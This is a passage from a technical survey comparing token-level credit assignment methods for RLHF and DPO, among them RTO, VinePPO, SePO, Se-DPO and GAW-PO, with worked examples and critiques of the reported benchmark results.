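1. It replaces each sentence with several variants and records the changes in the reward and in the sentence's embedding.
2. A regularised linear regression gives each sentence a vector $v_i$ that predicts the change in reward from the change in embedding.
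3. With $M$ the matrix of dot products between these vectors, the method looks for positive coefficients $b$ such that $(Mb)_i = 1/b_i$ for every sentence. Sentence $i$ receives the share $u_i / \sum_j u_j$ of the reward, where $u = Mb$.
4. A small network, which trains alongside the policy, assigns each token a positive weight and divides the sentence's reward in proportion.

The third step comes from Nash bargaining, a rule for dividing a joint gain. If two sentences have perpendicular vectors of length 2 and 1, they get two thirds and one third of the reward. All shares are positive, so this method has the same problem with signs as attention weights. Most of the extra computation comes from the variants. Ten sentences with four variants each would require 40 more reward-model scores.

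Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on HH-RLHF with a 2-billion-parameter reward model. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, their model won about 53 per cent of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 36.5 per cent. It won about 48 per cent and lost 43 per cent against SCAR, which estimates each token's marginal contribution to the score. Its lead over SCAR shrank to about 2 percentage points when a larger reward model was the judge.

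### Token rewards from a DPO model

Zhong and colleagues take the token rewards from a DPO model instead. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a policy $\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}$ on the preference pairs and then runs PPO with the reward

$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

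plus an ordinary reward model's score at the last token. This takes one extra DPO run and a pass of the DPO model over every sampled response. Zhong and colleagues offset the cost by using a reward model of only 1 billion parameters and a small value model.

They trained a supervised fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. To find out what caused the gain, they also delayed the token rewards to the end of each sentence or of the whole response, keeping the total the same. In another version, they subtracted the sum of the DPO log-ratios from the last token's reward, so the total equalled the reward model's score and the log-ratios served only as reward shaping.

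| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard, corrected for style |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO, at every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| RTO, delayed to the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO, delayed to the end of the response | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| Log-ratios as shaping only | 27.5 | 19.2 |

The three RTO versions have identical total rewards, so comparing them isolates the effect of density. Denser rewards did better on both benchmarks. The shaping version did about as well as full RTO, so the gain did not require changing the total reward. The comparison with ordinary PPO is less controlled because that run used a different reward model, with 8 billion parameters. DPO alone scored 17.4 on AlpacaEval 2, and SimPO, a variant without a reference model, scored 25.5.

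The two studies mostly differ about early training, although these results seem to contradict the case for sentence-level rewards. In Chen and colleagues' tests, training with rewards refined only at the token level was less stable early on at high learning rates, but it reached a higher final average reward than training with rewards allocated only by sentence. The full method reached the highest reward, but it also moved the model furthest from the reference model, which may account for some of the extra reward.

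Zhong and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for dense token rewards. With $A$ possible tokens and responses of length $H$, finding the best response from rewards for whole responses can take $A^H$ trials. If token rewards are available and the best response has a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$ under the model that defines the rewards, about $A^{\xi+1}$ trials are enough. For two possible tokens, 20 positions and $\xi = 5$, that is 64 trials instead of about a million. The proof assumes correct token rewards, but a DPO model provides only estimates.

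### Estimating values from repeated continuations

A developer can also leave the reward at the end and replace the value model. The state of a half-written response is just its text, so the policy can restart from any point as often as necessary. VinePPO, the method of Kazemnejad and colleagues, samples $K$ continuations from a state and averages their final rewards:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\text{continuation } k)$$

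If 3 of 9 continuations sampled from just before a step in a solution reach the correct answer, and 8 of 9 sampled from just after it do, the step's estimated advantage is 8/9 − 3/9, or 0.56. Every token in the step receives this advantage. The estimate is correct on average for any number of continuations $K$, but a single estimate is noisy. With nine continuations and a true chance of success of one half, the standard error of each success rate is 0.17.

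Kazemnejad and colleagues trained RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH and GSM8K, with rewards based on whether the final answer was correct. With $K$ = 9, VinePPO had the highest test accuracy on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO and a variant of DPO, and its lead was larger on the harder MATH problems. Each training step took up to five times as long as in PPO for the smaller model and up to twice as long for the larger. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the total time with the smaller model and two-thirds of the time with the larger. Increasing $K$ from 1 to 3 to 9 improved accuracy and also reduced the time taken to reach a given accuracy.

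None of these experiments used preferences. The method could in principle use a reward model's scores, and since every continuation is complete, the reward model would never have to score unfinished text. But each continuation would need its own score, and chat responses don't divide into steps as naturally as mathematical solutions do.

### Which methods keep the optimal policy

| Method | Total reward for a response | Optimal policy |
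|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Unchanged | Unchanged, but PPO's updates can be biased |
| RED | Lower by the prompt's score | Unchanged |
| RTO | Adds the DPO model's implicit reward | Changed |
| DPO log-ratios as shaping only | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Sentence, then token | Unchanged on paper | No guarantee as implemented |
| VinePPO | Unchanged | Unchanged |

RED and the shaping version of RTO are potential-based, so the invariance proof covers them. Full RTO has a different optimum. Substituting its total reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

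$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-\beta_1/\beta_2}\; \pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y \mid x)^{\beta_1/\beta_2}\; \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta_2}\Big)$$

With $\beta_1 = \beta_2$ and no reward model, the optimum is the DPO model, so PPO could at best reproduce it. Adding the reward model's score allows RTO to improve on the DPO model.

Chan and colleagues present attention-weighted rewards as potential-based, but the potential depends on the final score and the final attention weights, which the text so far does not determine. The optimal policy does not change, because every complete response keeps its total reward. But PPO evaluates each token by the rewards that come after it. Suppose one continuation of a half-written answer has a total reward of 1, with 90 per cent of the attention on the part already written, and another has a total of 0.8, with only 10 per cent there.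 The rewards still to come are 0.1 and 0.72, so PPO favours the worse response. The sentence-then-token rewards also depend on the finished response. Chen and colleagues' implementation uses the shares to rescale each token's advantage, so the unchanged total no longer guarantees the same optimum.

Developers can also learn a shaping function from data. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trains a small network on 64 auxiliary tasks and adds 0.3 times its output to the reward, with a penalty for departing from potential-based form. The claim that this preserves the optimal policy does not hold as stated. Without discounting, the added terms sum to the potential of the finished response minus that of the prompt. The proof assumes that this sum is independent of the policy, but it depends on which response the policy generates. Guaranteeing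 the same optimal policy would require the potential to be the same at the end of every response. The network therefore works more like a second reward model.

Chu reports that the method raised PPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 78.6 to 85.2 per cent. These scores are hard to reconcile with other work. Before further training, the Llama-3-8B base model scores 61.0 in Chu's results, whereas Sun and colleagues measured 24.6 for the stronger Instruct version.

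Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, propose a potential that predicts how much of a response remains, but have not yet tested it in reinforcement learning. As a pure shaping term, it could only speed up learning from a length penalty already in the reward, and could not make the optimal policy's answers shorter.

### Uninformative and exploitable token signals

RED depends on the reward model's scores for unfinished responses, but reward models are trained on complete ones. Nikulkov's tests showed that they are much less accurate than DPO models on half-finished responses, which is a reason to prefer DPO log-ratios as the potential. Inaccurate scores for unfinished responses do not change RED's optimal policy, but they add noise to the advantages. RED still beat the end-of-response reward when Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards that was as large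 as the normal variation between tokens. Accurate credit may therefore matter less than having some reward early in the response, though a comparison with a reward spread evenly across tokens would test this more directly.

Other token signals can lose their information because of how the developer trains the model. Some methods weight tokens by how surprising they are, by how much they reduce the model's uncertainty, or by how far the policy's probability has moved from the reference model's. Lafuente-Mercado (2026), in *ARCA*, argues that these signals can degenerate under LoRA. Surprise and uncertainty then mostly reflect the frozen original weights, and the differences from the reference model become tiny. The usual normalisation makes this worse:

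$$w_t = \frac{\alpha_t + \varepsilon}{\sum_k (\alpha_k + \varepsilon)}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the signal at token $t$ and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, and the signal is zero except at two of them, where it is 0.000001 and 0.000003. With ε = 0.0001, all the weights are almost equal. With ε = 10⁻⁹, the two tokens get 98 per cent of the credit, even though such small differences in signal may be meaningless. A developer can detect both faults by computing the effective number of tokens that share the credit, $1/\sum_t w_t^2$. It is about 100 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

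Lafuente-Mercado's alternative, ARCA, weights each token by the distance between the model's final hidden states with and without the LoRA matrices, which requires one extra pass through the model. In a small test with GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B and MATH problems, the weights were neither uniform nor extremely concentrated, and accuracy was competitive with other weightings but not clearly better. The weights show where training has changed the model, which is not necessarily where the response succeeded or failed. RTO does not normalise its log-ratios, so a DPO model trained with LoRA would give it weak token rewards rather than arbitrary ones.

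A policy can also exploit a token reward that changes the total. If the reward for filler text averaged 0.01 per token, 500 extra tokens would add 5 to the total, enough to outweigh a drop in quality. Zhong and colleagues include the reward model's score in RTO partly because it helps prevent extremely long or short responses.

Preserving the optimal policy does not correct a flawed reward, and better optimisation exploits the flaw more effectively. Li and colleagues combined a helpfulness score with a penalty for harm and trained LLaMA-7B with RLOO, which compares each response with others to the same prompt. Adding RED raised the helpfulness score from 1.3 to 2.3 but lowered the share of safe responses from 44 to 37 per cent. With PPO instead, RED made the responses somewhat safer. Chan and colleagues warn that attention rewards could also increase overoptimisation, although they saw no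 increase in their own runs.

### Final quality or faster learning

If training always reached the optimal policy, shaping could only speed it up. Chan and colleagues therefore expected shaping to improve the speed and stability of learning more than the final model. Their results on film reviews mostly fit this expectation. When they required longer reviews, ordinary PPO failed more often, but its successful runs ended about as well as those with short reviews. Every dense reward, including the one spread evenly over tokens, prevented these failures. At the standard review length, however, attention rewards also ended at a higher level than ordinary PPO.

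Zhong and colleagues' results are stronger evidence that dense token rewards produce better final models. RTO matched PPO's final result with about an eighth of the data. With more data, PPO soon levelled off while RTO kept improving, so RTO's advantage was not only faster learning. The shaping version of RTO must have the same optimum as PPO with the same reward model, and its high scores suggest that ordinary PPO stops well short of that optimum. But Zhong and colleagues did not report results for ordinary PPO with the smaller reward model, which would have tested this directly.

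VinePPO gives the cleanest evidence of a better final result, though only for mathematics. Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned PPO extensively, including λ, and then changed only the value estimates. VinePPO exceeded PPO's best accuracy and had higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy.

The baselines are weaker for preference data. Chan and colleagues did not tune extensively, and a sparse reward with a poorly chosen λ is easy to beat. Before using a DPO model or rescoring sentences, a developer can check whether the baseline is weak by raising λ towards 1 or spreading the reward evenly across tokens. If either change closes most of the gap with the dense reward, the problem was the distance between the early tokens and the reward, and finer credit assignment would add little.

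## Token weights inside direct preference losses

Developers can also put token-level credit into the DPO loss itself, without any reinforcement learning. The margin is a sum with one log-ratio per token, so each log-ratio can have its own weight:

$$\tilde\Delta = \sum_t \omega_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})} - \sum_t \omega'_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}$$

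In standard DPO every weight is 1. A weight multiplies the token's gradient, so it works much like a separate β for that token.

In run A, the margin of 5 could come from equal gains on 20 tokens or a gain on just one, and with β = 0.1 the DPO loss is 0.474 either way. Suppose a token presumed decisive has a weight of 10 and the other 19 have weights of about 0.53, which keeps the average at 1. Equal gains still give a loss of 0.474, but a gain of 5 on the heavily weighted token gives 0.007. The weighted loss favours changes to that token, which helps only if the token was decisive. Labels on whole responses cannot establish whether it was, so the weights have to come from another source.

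### Why the derivation of DPO no longer holds exactly

In the token-level derivation of DPO, each token's implicit reward includes a change in value. These changes cancel over a whole response, but not when the tokens have different weights. In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived a weighted loss in which the reward difference for a pair is φ + δ. Here φ is β times the weighted margin, and δ contains normalising constants that take too much computation to evaluate.

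Zhu and colleagues drop δ because it does not depend on the policy in training. They prove that dropping it never changes which of two policies gives a pair the higher preference probability. The proof is correct for one pair, but training averages the loss over many judgements. If judges prefer a response 80 per cent of the time, φ + δ should equal log 4, or 1.39. With δ = 1, the correct value of φ is 0.39, but the loss without δ pushes it to 1.39. The theorem would also imply that R-DPO has the same optimum as DPO, even though R-DPO adds a term for the difference in length to the margin to correct DPO's bias towards long answers.

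*Se-DPO* acknowledges that the constants don't cancel and calls its own weighted loss an approximation. Weights also break the invariance to potential-based shaping. In the earlier example of a four-token response, the original rewards (0, 0, 0, 1) and the shaped rewards (0.3, −0.2, 0.5, 0.4) both add up to 1. With weights of 1.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5, the weighted totals are 0.5 and 1.3. Support for weighted losses therefore has to come from experiments.

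### Dividing by length

The simplest change is to weight every token by 1 divided by the length of its response, so that the loss compares average log-ratios instead of totals. Suppose a 100-token response has an average log-ratio of 0.1 per token and a 400-token response has an average of 0.05. Their totals are 10 and 20, so DPO gives the longer response twice the implicit reward of the shorter one, whereas with length normalisation the shorter response gets twice the reward of the longer one.

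SimPO uses these weights, but it also drops the reference model and requires the preferred response to lead by a fixed margin γ. Its β looks large only because it is divided by the response length. Zhu and colleagues used values between 2.5 and 20, and for a 200-token response a β of 10 amounts to 0.05 per token.

Two studies provide response lengths for comparison. In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) trained both methods as baselines, adding a small supervised term to each. *Se-DPO* reports lengths for a third pair of models. The two benchmarks measure length in different units.

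| Model, study and benchmark | DPO | SimPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, *2D-DPO*, Arena-Hard | 578 | 539 | −7% |
| Qwen2-7B, *2D-DPO*, AlpacaEval 2 | 1,996 | 1,904 | −5% |
| Llama-3-8B, *2D-DPO*, Arena-Hard | 567 | 552 | −3% |
| Llama-3-8B, *2D-DPO*, AlpacaEval 2 | 1,883 | 1,879 | −0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, *Se-DPO*, Arena-Hard | 621 | 583 | −6% |
| Llama-3-8B, *Se-DPO*, AlpacaEval 2 | 1,837 | 1,825 | −0.7% |

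SimPO's answers are slightly shorter in every row. SimPO's other changes could also explain the difference, since neither study tested division by length alone. AlpacaEval's length correction also depends on more than average length. In *Se-DPO*, the correction lowered DPO's win rate from 40.8 to 38.2 per cent and raised SimPO's from 37.0 to 41.2, although their average lengths were almost equal.

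Li and colleagues weight each sentence by GPT-4's scores for qualities such as correctness and clarity, and compare the best sentences of the preferred response with the worst of the rejected one. Their method beat DPO by only 0.9 and 1.1 points on Arena-Hard. The 95 per cent intervals they report for Arena-Hard win rates extend about 2 points either way, so a difference between two models is uncertain by up to about 3 points, before counting variation between training runs.

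### Weights from other models

TIS-DPO, the method of Liu, Bai and colleagues, in *TIS-DPO*, starts from the idea that equal weights would be right if every token in a response had the same expected reward. Since real data are not like this, the method reweights the tokens to imitate a dataset that is, a technique known as importance sampling. It estimates each token's importance from the difference between the probabilities that two contrasting models give it. A developer can create the two models in any of these ways:

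- by giving the original model two opposing prompts
- by fine-tuning one copy on preferred responses and another on rejected ones
- by running DPO once with the normal labels and once with the labels swapped.

Liu and colleagues report large improvements over the baselines on helpfulness, harmlessness and summarisation. In a later test, described below, another group found a much smaller benefit on mathematics, coding and knowledge questions.

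TGDPO takes its weights from the implicit token rewards of an earlier DPO run, the same signal that Reinforced Token Optimization gives to PPO. If $\hat r_t$ is that reward, a token's weight is $1 + \alpha \hat r_t$ in the preferred response and $1 - \alpha \hat r_t$ in the rejected one. This strengthens the push towards tokens with positive rewards in the preferred response and away from tokens with negative rewards in the rejected one. In four settings with models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, TGDPO beat DPO by 1.7 to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 2.2 to 4.3 points on Arena-Hard.

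The published settings make these gains hard to attribute to the weights. For Llama-3-8B with labels from the PairRM preference model, Zhu and colleagues set α to 0.5 and computed $\hat r_t$ with β = 0.01. With these values, a token that the earlier run made seven times as likely gets a weight of 1.01, and a weight of 1.5 would require a log-ratio of 100. The loss used β = 0.1, so it should have been almost identical to ordinary DPO with β = 0.1. Yet TGDPO won 43.9 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, while DPO won 34.8 per cent. Raising α to 2 also made the loss converge within 50 steps, and such small changes in the weights could hardly have caused that. The code may scale the rewards differently from the formula, or the runs may differ in some other way.

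The source of the token rewards also appears to matter. Starting from a supervised fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, TGDPO had a win rate of 12.8 per cent with token rewards from DPO and 26.9 per cent with those from SimPO, compared with 16.4 per cent for SimPO alone.

### Training on selected tokens only

Selective Preference Optimization (SePO), from Yang and colleagues, sets most token weights to zero. A small "oracle" model trained on the preference pairs with DPO scores every token by its log-ratio. SePO keeps the highest-scoring 30 per cent of tokens in the preferred response and the lowest-scoring 30 per cent in the rejected one. In a 200-token response, 60 tokens have a weight of 1/60 and the other 140 have a weight of zero. SePO's final loss, like SimPO's, has no reference model, so SimPO is a better control than DPO. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

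| Policy | DPO | SimPO | SePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 5.7 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 12.8 | 11.8 | 14.3 |
| TinyLLaMA-Chat, 1.1B | 2.0 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 7.8 | 13.6 | 14.4 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 13.7 | 16.4 | 17.5 |

SePO leads SimPO by 0.8 to 2.5 points, but token selection may not be the cause. For LLaMA2-Chat-7B, the win rate rose from 8.4 to 14.8 per cent as the share of selected tokens grew from 10 to 50 per cent, then stayed near 14.7 per cent as the share grew to 90 per cent. Training on nearly all the tokens therefore worked about as well as training on the best half. This shows that a developer can ignore many tokens without lowering the win rate, but not that training on those tokens does harm.

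Rejected tokens had a different effect in the smallest model, TinyLLaMA. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of rejected tokens from 10 to 90 per cent, the win rate fell at four of the five settings for preferred tokens. This suggests that lowering the probability of more tokens in a rejected response can remove something useful.

Poor token selection can leave a model worse than it was before training. This happened to TinyLLaMA when the oracle was trained on less than 40 per cent of the data, and the threshold was higher for the larger models. SePO also did less well in mathematics and coding, where it beat the other methods in only 40 per cent of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that skipping tokens interrupts the chain of reasoning.

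On HH-RLHF, an older, lower-quality dataset, SePO was the only method that improved LLaMA2-Chat-13B. It raised the model's Arena-Hard win rate from 12.0 to 13.6 per cent, while DPO lowered it to 10.6. This is consistent with the idea that token selection filters out harmful training signals, but the differences are within the usual uncertainty for this benchmark.

### Credit learned during training

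All these weights stay fixed while the policy trains. *Se-DPO* instead updates its weights at every step, because only about a third of the most credited tokens stay the same from early to late training. In a separate DPO run on 2,000 pairs, the overlap was 56 per cent when tokens were ranked by the size of their implicit reward.

The method treats each implicit reward $\hat r_t$ as a true reward plus noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. If the noise is independent between tokens, the weights that make the weighted margin least noisy, for a fixed total of $\omega_t |r_t|$, are

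$$\omega_t \propto \frac{|r_t|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

A token with a reward of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01 scores 20, while one with a reward of 0.4 and a variance of 0.04 scores 10. After rescaling to an average of 1, the weights are 1.33 and 0.67, so the token with the smaller but more reliable reward gets more weight.

Neither quantity is observable, so Se-DPO uses the size of the current implicit reward and the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution as substitutes. The entropy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the measured variance of the implicit rewards. A network with 16 hidden units uses these two inputs to compute each token's weight, and the weights in each response average 1. For the first 4 per cent of training, all weights equal 1 because the implicit rewards are still close to zero.

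The weighting network is trained on the same preference loss as the policy, so it can lower the loss without any change in the policy. Suppose two tokens of a preferred response have implicit rewards of 0.3 and −0.1. With weights of 1 each, they add 0.2 to the margin, but with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 they add 0.4, which lowers the loss. Keeping the average weight at 1 prevents the network from inflating every weight, but not from shifting weight between tokens in this way.

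| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | DPO | Weights frozen early | TGDPO | Se-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 40.8 | 41.2 | 42.5 | 50.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 38.2 | – | 40.1 | 47.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 36.2 | 38.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 |
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 6.9 |

The first three rows are win rates in per cent. Se-DPO's lead over DPO is well outside the evaluation error on the first two benchmarks, and it still leads after the length correction even though its answers were 21 per cent longer. The lower MT-Bench score is a reason for caution. In a second run with different labels, the model scored above 9 for writing and humanities but only 3.9 for mathematics, 4.5 for reasoning and 4.6 for coding.

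The comparison with frozen weights is also weaker than it looks, because those weights date from the end of the initial phase, when the implicit rewards contained little information. Using weights from a finished run would be a fairer test of whether continual updating matters. The scores for DPO, SimPO and TGDPO match those of Zhu and colleagues exactly, so they probably come from the earlier runs.

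Se-DPO was sensitive to the length of the initial phase. For Llama-3.2-3B, the Arena-Hard win rate was 22.1 per cent without this phase, 28.8 with the default of 4 per cent of training, 22.8 with 20 per cent and 25.2 with 50 per cent. DPO scored 23.2. The win rate rose, fell and rose again as the phase lengthened, which suggests that much of the variation is noise, and *Se-DPO* reports no repeated runs.

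### Changing the comparison instead of the weights

Token-level DPO (TDPO), despite its name, leaves every weight at 1. It adds a term to the margin that measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model at each position:

$$\beta\Delta + \beta\big[D(y_w) - D(y_l)\big], \qquad D(y) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

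This divergence covers the whole vocabulary, whereas an ordinary log-ratio depends only on the token that appears in the response. The loss discourages drift from the reference model along the rejected response but allows it along the preferred one.

Zhu and colleagues found that TDPO scored within about 1 point of DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in all four of their main settings. They scaled the extra term by only 0.01, which may explain why it made little difference. In tests by Li and colleagues, TDPO scored 2.5 and 3.5 points below DPO on Arena-Hard.

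Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, change the unit of comparison. Their method, ADPO, divides each response into $m$ segments and applies the Bradley-Terry model to each pair of segments:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ADPO}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \sigma(\beta d_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the log-ratio for segment $i$ of the preferred response minus the log-ratio for segment $i$ of the rejected one. Oi and colleagues call $m$ the feedback length, to distinguish it from the number of tokens. With $m = 1$ the method is DPO, and with one segment per token it compares the two responses separately at every position.

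ADPO moves the sum over segments outside the sigmoid, which gives each segment its own weight in the gradient. Suppose β = 0.1 and two segments have margins of 50 and −20. DPO adds the margins to get 30 and gives both segments a weight of 0.05. ADPO gives the first a weight of 0.007 and the second a weight of 0.88, so training concentrates on the segment that is still wrong.

This treats one judgement as $m$ separate judgements. Preferring one whole essay to another does not imply that its fiftieth word is better than the other's fiftieth word, and once the essays diverge, the two words may be unrelated.

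Fine segments also change the overall strength of training. When a margin of 50 is spread evenly over 256 segments, each segment has a margin of 0.2 and a weight of 0.495, while DPO's weight is 0.007. ADPO therefore keeps updating the model long after DPO has almost stopped. A smaller β would also make DPO's updates last longer, so a sweep of β is needed to show how much the segments themselves contribute.

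With 256 segments, ADPO beat DPO on all four models that Oi and colleagues tested, by 1.1 to 3.7 points on GSM8K and by 1.4 to 3.0 points on a set of 500 MATH problems. The smallest MATH gain was therefore seven problems. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate was 40.3 per cent for DPO, 44.7 for SimPO and 45.8 for ADPO. The ADPO figure is for 128 segments, which scored highest of the segment counts tried on that benchmark. ADPO scored 44.6 with 256 segments and 41.0 with two, so most of its gain over DPO came from using more than two segments.

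### Weights from gradient alignment

The methods so far estimate how important a token is. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how lowering a token's probability would affect the preferred response. A rejected solution may contain correct arithmetic that the preferred solution also needs, but DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected solution.

The condition for likelihood displacement shows why this is a sensible quantity to measure. The gradient of the rejected response is the sum of its token gradients $g_{l,t}$. With weights on the rejected tokens, a small step changes the log-probability of the preferred response by

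$$\delta_w \approx c\,\Big(\|g_w\|^2 - \sum_t \omega'_t\; g_w \cdot g_{l,t}\Big)$$

Every rejected token with a positive dot product lowers the preferred response's likelihood, and every token with a negative one raises it. GAW-PO reduces the weights of the tokens that do the most damage. It computes the weights once, before training:

1. **Choose a smaller space.** A gradient over all 7 billion parameters for every token would be too expensive. GAW-PO attaches a low-rank adapter built from the largest singular values of each weight matrix and measures gradients only with respect to its roughly 160 million parameters. The adapter never trains.
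2. **Find the preferred direction.** The method adds up the gradients of the preferred response's tokens, dividing each by $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Without this step, a few surprising tokens would dominate the sum. It also averages the result over the whole dataset, to represent what preferred responses have in common.
3. **Score each rejected token.** The score $s_t$ is the larger of two dot products, one between the token's gradient and the direction for its own pair, and one with the dataset average. A single forward pass of automatic differentiation gives the dot products of all tokens with one direction, so the computer never has to store the separate gradients.
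4. **Turn scores into weights.** The method divides each score by the largest absolute score in the response and applies a sigmoid:

$$\omega'_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_k |s_k|}\right)$$

The developer then trains the full model with the weighted DPO loss. All preferred tokens keep a weight of 1.

The ratio in the sigmoid lies between −1 and 1, so the weights are between 0.27 and 0.73. A token unrelated to the preferred direction gets a weight of 0.5. GAW-PO therefore distinguishes between rejected tokens and also roughly halves the whole rejected term. The next example has three rejected tokens and uses $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$.

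| Rejected token | Dot product | GAW-PO weight | Uniform weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Third | −0.2 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Change in preferred response (DPO: −0.20) | | +0.69 | +0.52 |

The uniform weight is the average of the three GAW-PO weights. In this example it provides most of the benefit without using any information about individual tokens. DPO-Shift also applies a uniform weight, the constant factor $f$, to the rejected term.

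### The main test of GAW-PO

Dutulescu and colleagues trained the supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo-3-7B on about 209,000 preference pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. All of the benchmarks have checkable answers, so the scores were not affected by a judge model's bias towards long responses.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 39.86 |
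| DPO | 41.02 |
| SimPO | 40.63 |
| AAO (weights from matching tokens in the other response) | 40.52 |
| TI-DPO (weights partly from gradient size) | 40.91 |
| TIS-DPO | 41.34 |
| GAW-PO | 41.99 |

GAW-PO beat DPO by 0.97 points overall and TIS-DPO, the next-best method, by 0.65. Compared with DPO, it scored 4.4 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and 3.4 points higher on LiveCodeBench (coding), but 3.5 points lower on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

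Each score is the average of three runs. If the benchmarks vary independently, the published spreads imply a standard error of about 0.2 points for the difference between two averages. By this estimate, GAW-PO's lead is well above the noise, while TIS-DPO's 0.32-point lead over DPO is not. But the spreads may leave out much of the variation from training. The starting checkpoint was not trained in this experiment, yet its scores vary about as much between runs as those of the trained models, so most of the spread probably comes from sampling the answers.

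Learning rate is a larger concern. GAW-PO used 10⁻⁵, while DPO and most of the other baselines used 2 × 10⁻⁶. When Dutulescu and colleagues compared values of β, however, they used 10⁻⁵ for both DPO and GAW-PO, and the two methods behaved similarly when β was high. The headline result is for β = 0.1. Much of the 0.97 points could therefore come from the higher learning rate.

### What happens as β falls

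The stronger evidence for GAW-PO comes from low values of β, where the policy can move far from the reference model. Dutulescu and colleagues tried seven values from 0.2 to 0.002. DPO did best around 0.02 and lost almost all its performance by 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving as β fell and reached its highest average, 47.82, at 0.002, which also beat DPO's best result at any β.

Two controls at β = 0.002 tested whether a weaker rejected term was enough. One gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, the average of the GAW-PO weights, and the other drew each weight at random between 0 and 1. The table below also includes a variant of GAW-PO that sorts the preferred gradients into two clusters and compares tokens with both cluster averages instead of the overall average.

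| Weights on rejected tokens | All 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ | The other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.8 | 75.4 | 45.1 |
| GAW-PO, two clusters | 46.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| Uniform, 0.489 | 45.7 | 62.4 | 44.1 |
| Random | 44.5 | 53.9 | 43.5 |

The uniform weight prevented the collapse and scored 45.7, compared with 42.0 for GAW-PO at β = 0.1. So in these experiments, combining a low β with a weaker rejected term mattered more than the choice of tokens.

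Gradient alignment improved on the uniform weight by 2.1 points, and more than half of this gain came from HumanEval+, a coding benchmark. That part of the gain looks fragile, because the two-cluster variant also uses gradient alignment but scored close to the uniform weight there. With four or eight clusters, the HumanEval+ score returned to about 75.6. On the other ten benchmarks, both versions of GAW-PO in the table beat the uniform weight by about 1 point, which is probably a better estimate of what gradient alignment contributes.

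The random control is less informative because its weights vary more widely than GAW-PO's. Shuffling the GAW-PO weights among the tokens of each response would have kept both their average and their spread. There were also no controls at β = 0.1, so it's unclear whether alignment contributed to the headline result.

### The cost of the weights

| Method | Source of the weights | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
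| SimPO | Response length | None |
| TIS-DPO | Two contrasting models | Two DPO runs, in the version that Dutulescu and colleagues tested |
| TGDPO | An earlier DPO or SimPO model | One training run |
| SePO | A small DPO model | Training the small model and scoring every token |
| Se-DPO | The current policy and the reference model | 7% more training time |
| GAW-PO | Token gradients | 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for one training run |

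GAW-PO raises the total for a single run from 40 to 103 GPU-hours. A developer who trains seven models on the same data computes the weights only once, which adds 22 per cent to the total. SePO's oracle can be much smaller than the policy. An oracle with 410 million parameters raised the win rate of Pythia-6.9B from 5.0 to 13.0 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for DPO.

A uniform weight on the rejected term needs no extra compute. Computing GAW-PO's weights takes 63 GPU-hours, enough for one and a half ordinary training runs, which a developer could use instead to try a lower β with the rejected term at half strength. Token weights must beat that baseline to justify the extra compute, and of these methods only GAW-PO has been tested in a similar comparison.

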